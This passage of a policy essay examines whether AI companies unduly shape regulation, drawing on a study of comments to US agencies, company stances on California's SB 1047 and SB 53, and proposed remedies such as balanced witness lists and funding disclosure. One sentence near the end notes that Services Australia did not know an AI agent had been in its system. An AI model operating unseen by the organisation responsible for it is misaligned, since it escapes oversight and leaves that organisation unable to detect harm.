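Committees choose their witnesses, but anyone can comment when an American federal agency proposes a rule or requests information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to study whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests about AI from ten agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and other unsuitable files. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its performance against comments they had labelled by hand.

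Businesses formed the largest group, with 709 comments, but did not cite the most evidence. The table compares comments of equal length:

| Who commented | Citations, relative to a business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Businesses | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

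In the researchers' model, a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cites nearly ten. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. They were no more likely than other groups to cite themselves. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations of several types. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

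Tran and colleagues conclude that companies show little sign of capturing regulators through comments alone. They also think the industry is inconsistent in calling for evidence-based policy while citing so little evidence. That criticism is partly fair, but they count far more than frontier AI companies as "business". A cited website can also be a detailed technical report, and a company can know things about its own systems that no published source covers. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations, so a long list of sources could still support only one side.

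The study also doesn't show whether the comments changed anything. Tran and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that businesses influence final rules more than others do, though findings differ. In one analysis of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they read it.

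### Do the companies' defences hold up?

Defenders of the companies say that legislators need knowledge only the companies have, that some executives have asked for rules on their own firms, and that companies disagree with one another, so no single view prevails. SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is a test of all three claims because several companies had already told the Senate what they wanted.

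| Company | What it told the Senate in 2023 | What it did about SB 1047 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Require safety tests before release | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave the amended bill cautious support |
| OpenAI | License the most powerful models | Opposed the bill |
| IBM | Regulate particular uses, not the technology | Belonged to an alliance that opposed the bill |

The point about knowledge is true, and Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful. But legislators can accept a company's facts without accepting the policy it recommends. Senators needed to hear Amodei's account of how unreliable safety tests were. In 2023 he used it to argue that Congress should fund better tests, and he also asked Congress to make testing compulsory. Yew and Judge report that in his 2024 letter on SB 1047, he gave the immaturity of the science as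 a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He also saw benefits in pushing companies to develop that science, so he hadn't abandoned his earlier view, but he now used the same fact to support a more lenient recommendation.

Anthropic's requests also had an effect. The company asked for amendments in July 2024, and in August legislators made several of them, including dropping a planned state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic may have been right that the earlier version was too rigid. But Amodei had told the Senate that he was open to a new agency, and a requirement to pass tests before release also acts before harm occurs.

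The argument that executives have asked for rules on themselves is weaker in OpenAI's case. OpenAI objected to SB 1047 and argued that such rules should be federal, which was consistent with Altman's testimony. But his request for rules in the Senate did not mean that OpenAI would support a milder law elsewhere.

Anthropic is a better example for the defence. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the bill became law, and the law applies to it. The company said the bill would formalise practices it already followed. That fits what a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, that large companies may want to turn their own practices into law so that rivals have to match them. A law that companies support for this reason still benefits the public if the practices are good and less careful companies have to adopt them.

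Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more suspicious of such laws. He argues that legislators turn to interested companies for expertise, and that new laws written for a particular technology then tend to protect established firms. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large firms in technology have more often exploited existing rules than sought new barriers to competition, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could also try to bend an AI regulator to their interests. Other industries do take part in hearings. At the fourth hearing Leach studied, on journalism, three of the four witnesses represented media businesses or their trade associations.

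Disagreement between companies gave California's legislators a choice of views. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, Anthropic gave it cautious support, and Elon Musk backed it. But a range of company views can still leave out people whom no company represents. IBM's lobbying matched its testimony, and what it asked for also suited its business. The AI Alliance, to which IBM and Meta belong, opposed a bill that regulated models rather than uses, and asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill.

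A company getting what it wants does not prove capture either. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final text exempts much of it, though not software covered by the Act's bans, high-risk rules or transparency duties. Independent programmers and researchers wanted an exemption too. The Act also put duties on developers of general-purpose models, despite industry opposition.

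### What could reduce the companies' advantage?

A balanced witness list is the simplest remedy, since a committee chair can arrange one without a new law. The Commons business committee, which heard former employees before it heard the companies, later recommended protection for whistleblowers. This suggests that the choice of witnesses affected the recommendations, although the committee might have reached the same view from written evidence. No study appears to have compared committees with balanced lists to those without.

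Published questions worked reasonably well for House Democrats in August 2026 and could help here too. To compare testimony with lobbying, committees could ask each company to attach to its answers every letter it has sent about a named bill. A senator with Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 could ask Amodei why a new agency was acceptable in Washington but not in Sacramento.

Readers also need to know who pays the experts. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying what these were. The House already requires witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and payments from foreign governments related to the subject of a hearing, but not research funding from companies.

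Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded from outside industry. Congress once had its own advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote reports for committees from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Such advisers can tell legislators whether a company's technical objection is sound or an excuse. But it matters who pays them. One academic interviewed said some technical jobs in government depend on outside funding, which companies can provide. The former staffer thought technical experts sometimes make congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. That could reflect better judgement or industry influence, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

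Another proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), would have government license private regulators, whose services AI companies would buy. Officials might then have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The paper, co-written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, concedes that a private regulator might help its customers cheat. The White House accord carries the same risk, but it includes no government licence that officials could withdraw from a lax auditor.

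Dickinson would rather have legislators leave most cases to long-standing general law, such as the law on fraud and compensation for harm. Companies would then have fewer new statutes to influence. However, courts usually act after someone has been harmed and has found out who did it. Services Australia, for example, did not know that an AI agent had been in its system.

Casper and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the shortage of evidence. They propose 15 goals for laws meant first to help governments identify and study risks, and find that the United States, Britain, the EU, China and three other countries could all do more to meet them. Mandatory incident reports, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome, would serve this purpose. A committee would then know about an incident before an executive testified, and would depend less on the executive's account of it.
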